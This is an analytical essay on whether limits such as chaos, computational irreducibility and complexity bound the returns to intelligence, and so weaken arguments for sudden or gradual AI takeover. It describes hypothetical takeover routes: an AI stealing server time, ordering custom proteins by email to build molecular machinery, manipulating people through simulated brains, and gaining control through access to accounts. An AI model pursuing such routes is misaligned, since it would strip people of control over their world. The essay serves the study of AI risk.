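# Do Limits on What Intelligence Can Achieve Weaken Both Sudden and Gradual AI Takeover Arguments?

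## What are returns to intelligence, and why do takeover arguments depend on them?

In an AI takeover, AI systems rather than people end up deciding what happens in the world. Much of the thinking about this goes back to a 1965 passage by the statistician I. J. Good. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every person at intellectual activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Writers now call such a machine a *superintelligence*, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the debate much of its vocabulary.

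To control people, a superintelligence would have to turn its intelligence into results in the world. *Returns to intelligence* are how much more an agent achieves in the world for a given increase in its cognitive ability. They diminish when each further increase adds less. The political writer Richard Hanania, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, thinks the biggest problem with the case for AI doom is its assumption that the returns do not seriously diminish. Sceptics give four main reasons to think they do: some systems can't be predicted, some computations have no shortcut, gaining knowledge requires waiting for experiments, and the cleverest people seldom hold power. The third reason is called the *experiment bottleneck*, a limit on progress set by how fast data can be gathered from the world, however fast one thinks.

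### What "intelligence" covers

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky usually takes intelligence to mean "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization is steering the future toward outcomes ranked high in some preference ordering, as a chess program steers the board toward winning positions. "Cross-domain" means that the optimization works in many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also finds good designs in many domains, but it is less "efficient" than the engineer because it works slowly and uses a huge amount of computation.

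If intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals, nobody can ask about the returns to it, because whoever achieves more is more intelligent by definition. When someone asked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel what intelligence is, he answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person pointed out that Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concedes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that he had basically defined intelligence as power. So for this debate, intelligence has to mean cognitive ability (inferring, predicting, planning, designing, reading other people and persuading them), judged apart from the money, office, allies or weapons the agent happens to have. We can then investigate how much cognitive ability helps an agent gain those things.

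Bostrom describes three ways of having more intelligence. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, summarised them in *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot. Grace compares these to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

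The returns can differ among the three forms of intelligence. In Grace's example of finding a fact on the internet, a person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one would. The ten people would do much better at a job that splits neatly into parts. Bostrom expects that each form could eventually produce the others, so all three could come to handle the same tasks. He also has little doubt that machines can far surpass people, since their components could run some ten million times faster than neurons and their owners could copy the software at will. Neither claim establishes how much the extra thinking would accomplish.

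### Getting smarter and getting more done

*Returns to reinvestment* are how much smarter AI becomes for a given amount of effort spent on improving it. They differ from returns to intelligence, which are how much more an AI achieves by being smarter. Suppose Company A's AI schedules the cranes at a port. Its returns to reinvestment are high, because each year of research doubles its score on reasoning tests, from 100 to 200 to 400. But its returns to intelligence are low, because the port was already moving 95 per cent of the cargo its quays can physically take, so even a perfect schedule adds only the last 5. Company B's AI looks for new medicines. Its returns to reinvestment are low, because a year of research raises its score only from 100 to 101, and the next year to 102. Yet its returns to intelligence are high, because each extra point doubles the number of working medicines it finds.

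Yudkowsky's paper is about reinvestment. He borrows the multiplication factor *k* from nuclear reactors, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. For AI, *k* is the further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. At *k* = 0.9, one unit leads to 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, for a total of ten units. At *k* = 1.1, the fiftieth round alone adds more than a hundred units. Yudkowsky calls the case below one a "fizzle", the case slightly above one a "combustion" and the case far above one an "explosion". One argument for the fizzle is that improvement grows only as the logarithm of the work put in. A thousand units of work would then produce 3 units of improvement (in base 10). Feeding those 3 back in gives the logarithm of 1,003, about 3.001, so the process stalls.

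The length of each round matters as much as *k*. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that arrive late. Yudkowsky notes that with the same *k* and only prompt neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, similarly argues that we can't tell how fast an AI feedback loop would run just from knowing it exists, since technology already helps to improve technology and nobody calls that an explosion.

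The two kinds of return are connected through AI research. Improving AI is itself a job, so how much more a smarter AI gets done *at AI research* feeds into *k*. Writers often conflate the two here. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, for instance, gives the standard argument that a self-improving AI gains a compounding advantage over its rivals, at a speed that depends on "returns to intelligence" not substantially diminishing. At that stage, the argument needs high returns to reinvestment. These don't establish that the resulting AI could take over a country, which Company A's crane scheduler, for example, could not do.

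### Slopes, ceilings and contests

"Diminishing returns" can describe a curve that rises ever more slowly or a curve that approaches a limit. Two made-up rules for turning ability *x* into results show the difference. If results equal log *x* (again to base 10), raising ability from 10 to 100 adds one unit of results, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds another. Each point of ability adds less than the one before, but the results have no upper bound. If results equal 1 − 1/*x*, the same steps raise them from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, and they stay below 1 however large *x* gets.

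If ability grows tenfold every year, the AI gains one unit of results each year under the logarithm, for as long as the growth lasts. Under the rule with a ceiling, it gains almost nothing after the first couple of years. High returns to reinvestment can therefore make up for a falling slope, but they can't raise a ceiling. This makes evidence that the slope falls a much weaker objection than evidence of a ceiling near human level.

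*Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has none, since a competent adult already plays it perfectly. Fork design has very little, as Grace reckons forks are already about 95 per cent as good as they can be. Calculators showed that mental arithmetic had an enormous amount. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the tasks that would matter in a takeover, but says that to her knowledge the question is open.

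Contests complicate all of this, because what counts in a contest is the gap to the rival. Yudkowsky points out that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only a linear gain in how many moves ahead it can search, which seems to bring a linear gain in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. That is a textbook falling slope. But a given gap in rating means a given chance of winning, however strong both players are. The usual formula for the expected score of a player who leads by $d$ points, counting a draw as half a win, is

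$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

In chess, a player with a 200-point Elo lead has an expected score of about 0.76 per game, and a 400-point lead raises that to about 0.91. If each doubling of computing power added 50 points (a round number for illustration), a player with sixteen times its opponent's computing power would take about three quarters of the score. That is a small return on the extra computing power if the aim is to play better chess, but a large one if the aim is to win the match.

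Making both sides of a contest more capable can also leave the outcome unchanged. Grace imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence attorneys, with the same verdicts as before. In a zero-sum contest, she writes, AI systems can probably beat humans, but they cannot get more out of the situation than humans ever got. Beating humans may still be enough to gain control. However, greater intelligence gives an advantage only where there is room to play better. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, even if one is more intelligent.

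### Sudden, gradual and multipolar

In a *sudden takeover*, often called "foom", one AI improves itself within hours to months, gains an overwhelming lead and takes control. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals server time until it can predict how proteins fold. It then emails laboratories to order custom proteins, which it uses to build molecular machinery. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The lead required depends on the opposition. As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

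In a *gradual loss of control*, humans lose influence over years or decades as AI systems take over work and decisions, with or without any plan to seize power. Low cost can drive this as well as high intelligence. An AI reaches *cost parity* when it does a job as well as a person at no higher cost. Once it is cheaper, an employer has a reason to prefer it even if it is no more intelligent than the person it replaces. Patel expects something similar, with automated firms outcompeting everyone else "in normal capitalist ways" and no single AI needing to outthink the world.

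A *multipolar* world has many AI systems and owners of comparable strength, none dominant. Humans may or may not keep any power in such a world. As Bostrom notes in the chapter that *Superintelligence 17* summarises, a multipolar world is harder to forecast in one respect than a world with a single ruler, because one has to know how the agents would interact.

How fast a takeover happens, how many AIs carry it out and how violent it is are independent questions, although people tend to assume it would be either fast, violent and the work of one machine, or slow, peaceful and the work of many. A thousand companies could own AIs that all improve tenfold in a month, and none of them would pull ahead. One developer could build up a decisive lead over twenty years. A sudden takeover might succeed by blackmail without any deaths, and a gradual one might end in a war.

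The answers may still tend to go together. In a comment on Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such fast changes, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. He noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would still have only a modest fraction of the world's output. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI forecasting, took a different view in his 2019 essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. A "soft takeoff" is a gradual rise in what AI can do.

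### The two routes in Grace's outline

Grace's 2022 essay lists the gaps she saw in the argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. As she summarises the argument, if people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed. The outcomes these systems aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. The argument concludes that enough systems with bad goals will exist that they could together take control of the future from humans. By "superhuman" Grace means only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, which is a much lower bar than superintelligence.

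Returns to intelligence matter at that last step, for which Grace gives two routes. One is rapid destruction by AI systems that might be extraordinarily good at designing technology and at strategic scheming, or might become so through a cycle of self-improvement. She allows that this could take exceptionally high intelligence, or that minds only mildly beyond our own might come up with highly destructive ideas. If such ideas lie just past human reach, a limit on intelligence somewhat above that level would not protect us from them.

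In the other, slower route, AI systems gradually come to control the future by accruing power and resources. Grace writes that these would be more available to the AIs than to humans "because of the AI having far greater intelligence". Read literally, this means that the slow route also depends on returns to intelligence, so a sceptic who showed that far greater intelligence brings little extra power would weaken the arguments for both routes.

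Grace doubts that the argument for the slow route justifies this premise. She distinguishes two claims that the premise might rest on. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to have a still larger share of it later. The second is that whoever has more intelligence will tend to end up with a larger share of control, even against a rival who starts with more of everything else. She knows of no reason to expect the second claim to hold. AI systems start without property or votes, and while that remains true, the slow route needs the second claim. If people had already handed AIs a large part of the world's work and decisions, the first claim might be enough, and the AIs might need to be only competent and cheap.

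So the limits sceptics propose may weaken the case for one route to takeover much more than the other. They may weaken only the scenario in which one AI outthinks everybody, or also those in which people slowly lose control to many systems. This depends on how much extra intelligence each scenario requires, at which tasks and against which opponents, and on whether low cost, large numbers and human willingness to delegate could lead to the same outcome without that extra intelligence.

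## Does chaos limit what a smarter planner can achieve?

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos rules out the perfect foresight that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814. Laplace described an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse all of it. It would see the future as clearly as the past. If the world worked that way, a smarter planner could always see further ahead. Heninger and Johnson wrote for AI Impacts, a group that researches the likely effects of advanced AI. Their definition allows a superintelligence any amount of memory and computing power, so long as it obeys the laws of physics.

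In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Mathematicians call this *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*. If a forecaster's measurement of the starting state is off by $\delta_0$, then after a time $t$ the forecast is off by about $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. The growth rate $\lambda$ is the system's *Lyapunov exponent*. The forecast stays useful until its error reaches the largest one the forecaster can tolerate, $\Delta$. Solving for that time gives

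$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}\right)$$

If $\Delta$ is the error the forecaster would make by guessing the long-run average, then $T$ is the *prediction horizon*, the time after which a forecast is no better than that guess. For weather, the long-run average is the usual conditions for the place and date.

Once forecasters know how the system works, they can lengthen $T$ only by shrinking $\delta_0$, and the logarithm makes this expensive. Suppose errors double every day. Halving the starting error then buys one extra day of forecast, making it a thousand times smaller buys ten days, and making it a million times smaller buys twenty. Extra thinking can remove mistakes in the calculation, but it can't supply digits that nobody measured. (Computational irreducibility is a separate obstacle, which would remain even for a planner who knew the starting state exactly.)

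Logarithmic returns diminish but have no ceiling. Chaos imposes a ceiling only if the starting error can't shrink below a certain size, as in pinball, or if smaller errors grow faster, as may be the case with the weather.

### Twelve bounces

In an essay for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger works through an idealised game of pinball. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the player wants the ball to bounce between them for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gaps $L$ between them are 5 cm.

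Picture two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance $d$ apart. They meet the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, so they leave in slightly different directions, with an angle of at least $2d/R$ between them. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least $2L/R$ times as far apart as before. With Heninger's numbers that is a factor of five per bounce, so after $N$ bounces

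$$d_N \geq 5^N d_0$$

If the starting error is the size of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ metres, twelve bounces multiply it by $5^{12}$, or about $2.4 \times 10^8$. The error is then 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so one path could hit the middle of the disk while the other missed it.

Better equipment helps very little. A launcher accurate to $10^{-7}$ metres would keep the ball predictable for seven to eight bounces. Making it a thousand times more accurate, down to the size of an atom, would extend that to twelve. Each thousandfold improvement adds $\ln 1000 / \ln 5$, or about 4.3, bounces.

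Heninger treats atomic precision as the limit because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which nothing can have both an exact position and an exact velocity. This overstates the principle's effect, which is smaller for heavier objects. By a rough calculation, the principle would allow an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second about ten million times more than atomic precision, enough to add about ten bounces. A better reason to stop at atomic size is that the surfaces of the ball and disks are made of atoms, so they are bumpy at that scale. Whether the limit is 12 bounces or 22, no amount of intelligence can exceed it if nobody touches the ball after the launch.

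### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

The traditional limit for weather forecasts is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. People usually credit the limit to Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist behind the phrase "butterfly effect".

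Lorenz argued in 1969 that each improvement in measurement extends a weather forecast by less than the one before, because an error in the shape of one thundercloud grows much faster than an error in the position of a storm system a thousand kilometres wide. If the first halving of the error added four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, the total gain would never exceed eight days. If errors always doubled at the same rate, there would be no such limit. In modern models, the limit is slightly beyond two weeks. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that cutting the starting errors of current forecasts tenfold would extend useful forecasts to about 15 days in the middle latitudes. Other experiments they cite found limits of 17 days there and over 20 in the tropics.

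Vonich and Hakim ran their own experiment with GraphCast, a machine-learning forecasting model trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015. They took 732 starting times in 2020. Because they already knew the weather that followed, they could adjust each starting state little by little until the forecast matched the next two weeks as closely as possible. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere, and they cut the forecast error at ten days by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim fitted a 32-day stretch. Those forecasts stayed useful by a standard measure for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33.

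This method was meant to show that starting states exist from which a forecast can stay good for a month. It can't be used to forecast next month's weather, because it requires already knowing that weather. An adjusted starting state might also improve a forecast by cancelling out GraphCast's own flaws. The same starting states reduced error at day four by 21 per cent in a different model, Pangu-Weather, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

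A follow-up experiment made this worry more serious. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting weather unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. That cut the error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent from adjusting the starting weather. Giving the model a separate correction for each day cut the error by 87 per cent, though with that much freedom the model may just be memorising the stretch it has to match. Vonich and Hakim write that these results make them less certain that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit.

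Machine-learning models also seem to lack the fast growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's ceiling depends. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, ran four recent models from a single date in June 2021 and found that they struggled to reproduce this growth. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the problem to training data that leave out small, fast air movements. They tested this explanation on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Models trained on the full data did show rapid error growth, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran Pangu-Weather in steps of one hour rather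 than 24, small errors also grew quickly, and its forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

A model that barely represents small errors can't easily show whether they limit how far ahead we can forecast the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim gave a reasonable answer in their original paper. GraphCast was tracking real weather, and if small errors wiped out all skill after two weeks, no starting state should have let it do so for a month. They suggested that small errors might have little effect on large weather systems. Their follow-up weakens that answer, because GraphCast's match with the real weather may have come partly from tuning. The two-week limit is still in dispute, but nobody has yet beaten it by a wide margin in a real forecast of a particular day's weather.

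The same research gives a reason to distrust confident claims of impossibility. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about $10^{30}$ years of records. About 40 years was enough for AI models to beat the best physics-based ones on many measures. They seem to have done this by learning how small movements affect large ones without tracking the small ones. Chen and colleagues report the AI models' advantage for forecasts of up to ten days, well inside the traditional limit. So there was still room to improve weather forecasts, even if the limit on how far ahead they can reach has hardly changed.

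### Plots, persuasion and copied brains

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), written mainly by Heninger and Johnson, applies this to scenarios about dangerous AI. In one story that circulates among people who worry about AI, an AI confined to a computer says something to its keeper, who then speaks in a slightly different tone to the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with tiny factories building something lethal. Heninger and Johnson think this is ridiculous because a chaotic system somewhere along the chain will disrupt it. They admit that they have only heard the story, never found it in print, and that few people's fears depend on it. Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI ordering custom proteins by email, for example, is much less exposed to chaos because the AI could check whether each parcel had arrived and reorder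 if it hadn't.

Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to persuasion. A superintelligence might simulate someone's brain, try thousands of messages on the copy and send the one that worked best. But chaos in neurons typically amplifies errors in less than a second. They infer that, wherever a brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original after about a second. Beyond that point, the best way to predict people might be the rules of thumb they already use on each other, just as the historical average for a date predicts the weather a month ahead better than a detailed simulation does. In that case, the limit on manipulation could be fairly low. Heninger and Johnson suggest checking how effective the most successful human brainwashing is, but they hadn't done so.

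However, a persuader rarely needs to know exactly what someone will do. A fraudster who knows that one person in fifty will pay can write to five thousand people and expect about a hundred payments, without knowing who will send them. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't. A simulated brain that soon diverged from the real one might still show roughly how often the person would agree to a request. Heninger and Johnson answer that the statistics can also change chaotically, but it is unknown whether this happens in the brain or how much it affects behaviour. They also give reasons why people are partly predictable despite chaos. For instance, the relevant parts of the brain may not be behaving chaotically, or their average behaviour may be stable.

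AI Impacts adds three more general caveats. Most systems people care about have many variables, which makes them hard to prove chaotic. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system or make it irrelevant. They can also sometimes control which pattern of chaotic motion occurs. AI Impacts calls its page a "springboard for discussion" and doesn't treat chaos as a guarantee of safety. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, partly because the distant future is so hard to predict. Heninger and Johnson think this is unlikely, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

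### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger concludes from pinball that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently. His critics reply that control can replace prediction, and they often cite a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that what we cannot predict, we shall control.

Suppose a small device nudges Heninger's ball after every bounce and can place it within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path. By the next disk, the error has grown to about half a millimetre. The device then brings it back to a tenth, and the ball can keep bouncing for as long as the device works. With the same accuracy at launch but no further nudges, the ball would be off course by more than the radius of a disk after four bounces. Even atomic precision at launch would keep it on course for only twelve. With repeated correction, a planner only has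 to predict as far ahead as the next correction.

Some methods of control don't require measurement. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over at the slightest disturbance, but shaking its pivot up and down fast enough keeps it upright. This also works on a double pendulum, which is two rods hinged end to end and a standard example of chaos when it swings freely.

Controlling these systems takes equipment and continuing access. Something has to shake the pivot or touch the ball at every bounce, and control ends when someone cuts the power. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but that really steering it would mean adjusting the inputs every day as new errors grew. An AI that can send only one message can't make such corrections.

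The motor that shakes the pendulum also has no intelligence. It works because it acts quickly and constantly. So an AI could get around chaos by controlling a system, but the pendulum doesn't show that greater intelligence would give it that control. An AI of ordinary ability with permanent access to a company's accounts might have more control over the company than a far smarter one that could only write it a letter.

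Unlike pendulums, people can also correct a small disturbance before chaos amplifies it. A company that notices its costs drifting upwards, for example, will usually cut them. Defenders can even make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If a guard rolls dice to pick each night's route, studying the guard for longer won't reveal tomorrow's route.

A planner can also choose a plan that avoids chaos. Professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They keep it away from the disks, where nobody can predict its path. Heninger describes this strategy himself, and his critics think it refutes his conclusion, since a limit on predicting the ball doesn't limit the score. I think the critics are right about pinball. Outside pinball, avoidance works only if some predictable route leads to the goal and opponents can't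 block it. Even in pinball, Heninger notes, some ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and he guesses that the designers wanted to bring the chaos back. An AI that gained influence by doing useful work for pay would need few long-range forecasts, while one that started a war would face opponents trying to surprise it.

Critics also object that the same reasoning would seem to show that humans can't carry out ambitious plans, since humans can't predict chaotic systems either. Yet the Apollo crews reached the Moon, partly by correcting their course on the way. This refutes the claim that chaos makes ambitious plans impossible, but Heninger and Johnson claim only that intelligence has diminishing returns in chaotic systems, and they accept that many tasks leave plenty of room for improvement. To show that chaos would stop a takeover, a sceptic would need to argue that people already exploit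 nearly all the predictable order in the world, leaving little for a smarter mind to use. That is hard to believe unless human science and technology are also about to stall.

In a contest, chaos affects both sides, and an AI needs only to do better than its opponents. Chaos adds luck, which helps the weaker side most when everything depends on one attempt. Suppose an AI would win three quarters of the rounds in a contest of pure skill, but a coin toss decides half the rounds. The AI then wins 62.5 per cent of all rounds on average. In a single round, it has more than a one in three chance of losing. Over a hundred rounds, it has about a 99 per cent chance of winning the majority. Bad luck could easily ruin one bid for power, but good and bad luck would mostly cancel out over thousands of small business decisions.

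## Does computational irreducibility leave a superintelligence without shortcuts?

Chaos limits planners because they can't measure the starting state of a system exactly. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who runs a software company, has described an obstacle that would remain even if they could. A process is *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find its outcome is to run it step by step. A planet's orbit is reducible, at least in the idealised case of one planet and one star. As Pioneer Works' *Picture This* explains, a formula gives the planet's position after a million orbits without tracing each one. Wolfram believes that many other processes have no such formula, in which case a superintelligence couldn't skip ahead in them any more than we can.

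### Rule 30

Wolfram's favourite example is a *cellular automaton*, a row of black and white cells that changes step by step under a fixed rule. Under Rule 30, a cell's next colour depends on two things: whether its left neighbour is black, and whether the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. If exactly one of these is true, the cell is black in the next row. Otherwise it is white. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell grows like this:

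```
      1
    1 1 1
  1 1 0 0 1
1 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

The middle column starts 1, 1, 0, 1 and continues without any apparent pattern. Wolfram (2019) reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that it doesn't settle into a cycle in the first billion steps, which contain 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones. The obvious way to find the *n*th cell is to compute the rows above it, which takes roughly *n*² cell updates.

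Rule 30 is also chaotic. In *A New Kind of Science and the Future of Mathematics*, Wolfram notes that small changes to the pattern always grow. But chaos doesn't explain why the middle column is hard to predict, because the starting state, one black cell, is known exactly and finding the column still takes all that computing.

Other systems are chaotic but easy to skip ahead in. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by ten, drop the whole-number part and repeat, so that 0.3749 becomes 0.749 and then 0.49. Any error in the starting number grows tenfold at each step. But someone who knew every digit of the starting number could find the result of the millionth step by deleting the first million digits after the decimal point.

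### What mathematicians have proved

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible. In 2019, Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about it, including whether finding the *n*th cell of the middle column takes at least on the order of *n* steps. Elementary CA Zoo, an anonymous reference site, still listed all three as unproved in May 2026. Even if finding the cell does take that many steps, a large shortcut could still exist. A method that took *n* steps would find the millionth cell in about a million operations, compared with roughly a trillion for the obvious method. Another question is whether the column ever starts repeating. The closest result is Erica Jen's 1986 proof that no two columns can both do so.

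Wolfram's broader case rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence. Wolfram writes in *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View* that it implies Rule 30, a hurricane and a human brain all carry out equally sophisticated computations, so a brain can't predict Rule 30 faster than by running it. The principle is a conjecture. Mathematicians have proved that a related rule, Rule 110, can carry out any computation given enough time and space, and even *Why Stephen Wolfram's research program is a dead end* (2020), a hostile essay, accepts the proof. Whether Rule 30 can also do this is unsolved, according to Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize*. A proof that it can wouldn't settle whether there is a shortcut for computing its middle column, because a system that can run any program can also run programs whose output is easy to predict.

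A long failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists, as the history of π shows. Wolfram recounts that until the 1990s, people assumed that finding a particular digit of π meant computing all the digits before it. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a method that skips them, although it still takes at least on the order of *n* steps to reach the *n*th digit.

People often confuse irreducibility with NP-hardness, a concept from complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem takes grows with its size. Mathematicians have proved that the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, is *NP-hard*. This means that a fast method for solving every case exactly would also yield fast methods for a huge class of other problems. Most mathematicians expect that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Rule 30 is easy by the standards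 of complexity theory, since doubling *n* only quadruples the work.

A predictor that can't skip the steps of an irreducible process can still run them faster than the process does. For example, a computer that updates a billion cells a second can easily predict a Rule 30 machine that produces one row a day. This rarely works for physical objects in full detail, because simulating every atom in an object requires a computer with far more atoms than the object has.

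### Wolfram on AI

In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram argues that AI will never answer every scientific question, because irreducible processes will always produce surprises. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, then gave it the first half of new patterns to continue. It predicted simple behaviour well but got complicated behaviour only vaguely right. The network was tiny by current standards, and Wolfram grants that new methods could change his conclusions. An AI could also run the automaton's rule directly instead of trying to predict the result.

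Wolfram thinks every irreducible process contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, features that someone can predict without following every step. For example, Rule 30 has regular stripes on its left side, and the boundary between them and the apparent disorder drifts left by about a quarter of a cell per step. Nobody can track the molecules in a room, but the pressure and temperature of the air obey simple laws. Wolfram says science works within these pockets, and he expects AI to help find more of them. His argument therefore rules out an AI that knows everything, but it doesn't show that people have already found most of the useful pockets.

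Wolfram's own discoveries suggest that an AI could have an advantage even where there are no shortcuts. In 2000 he had a computer go through possible axioms for logic one after another. It found a single axiom with six operations, when the simplest system known before had used nine. He writes that he could never have constructed it himself. The search took computing power rather than insight, so an AI with more computers than its rivals would be better at searches like this.

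Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed AI risk on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in November 2024. According to the episode description, MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity because it could develop goals that diverge from human values. Wolfram questioned whether AI systems would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears. He repeatedly returned to irreducibility. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a blog post, notes his remark that he has long been used to facing computers smarter than he is. One commenter in the online discussion *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* tentatively suggested that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on irreducibility. That seems right, since a chess program can beat people without following every line of play to the end of the game.

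### Can people build what they can't model?

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith defend a stronger thesis in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* and in a Digital Trends interview, *Why AI will never rule the world*. They argue that machines can't have intelligence or a will, because every AI system is mathematical and nobody can model either one mathematically. A machine without a will can't have an evil will, so in their view we have only the people who use machines to fear. Landgrebe adds that scientists can't fully explain how even the most primitive bacterial cell works.

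However, people can build things they can't write equations for. Landgrebe recalls telling customers that the chatbots they wanted wouldn't work, because "we cannot model this type of system properly". Companies have since built chatbots that millions of people use, and they did so by training networks on examples, without a mathematical model of conversation. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that these chatbots still have no will, but this does little to weaken the argument for a gradual loss of control, because an employer can replace its staff with software without a will.

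The point about complex systems is more plausible if it means that nobody will ever have a complete model of a society. But no ruler has ever had one. Governments raise taxes and win wars using crude statistics and a lot of guesswork, and an AI would only have to guess somewhat better than they do.

### Good enough answers

The writer Ramez Naam has used complexity theory to argue against an intelligence explosion. He calculates that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. (Twice the ability gives √2, or about 1.4, times the intelligence, and 1.4 is 70 per cent of 2.) In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replies that the AI could copy itself, which would already give it a successor as intelligent as itself.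 He also objects that Naam holds the AI's computing power fixed, when the AI could acquire more.

Gwern also argues that hardness proofs usually concern finding the exact answer in the worst case, while people mostly face ordinary cases and can accept a good approximation. There are about 60 quadrillion possible round trips through just 20 cities, yet researchers have found the shortest round trip through a set of 85,900. By 2007 they had also found a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length.

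Small improvements can also be worth a lot. Gwern notes that shipping companies keep only a few per cent of their revenue as profit. If a company spends $97 to earn $100, cutting its costs by 1 per cent raises its profit from $3 to almost $4. Over time that advantage could drive its rivals out of business, and software wouldn't have to be superintelligent to cut costs by that much.

Some problems are hard in ordinary cases too. Encryption relies on problems that are nearly always too hard to solve, so a superintelligence might be no better than anyone else at breaking a good cipher by calculation. Gwern answers that attackers bypass the cipher. Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the US National Security Agency planted bugs in computers it intercepted in the post, tapped cables and obtained keys through legal orders. But those methods depended on agents, legal authority and submarines, so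 they are better evidence of what power can achieve than of what intelligence can.

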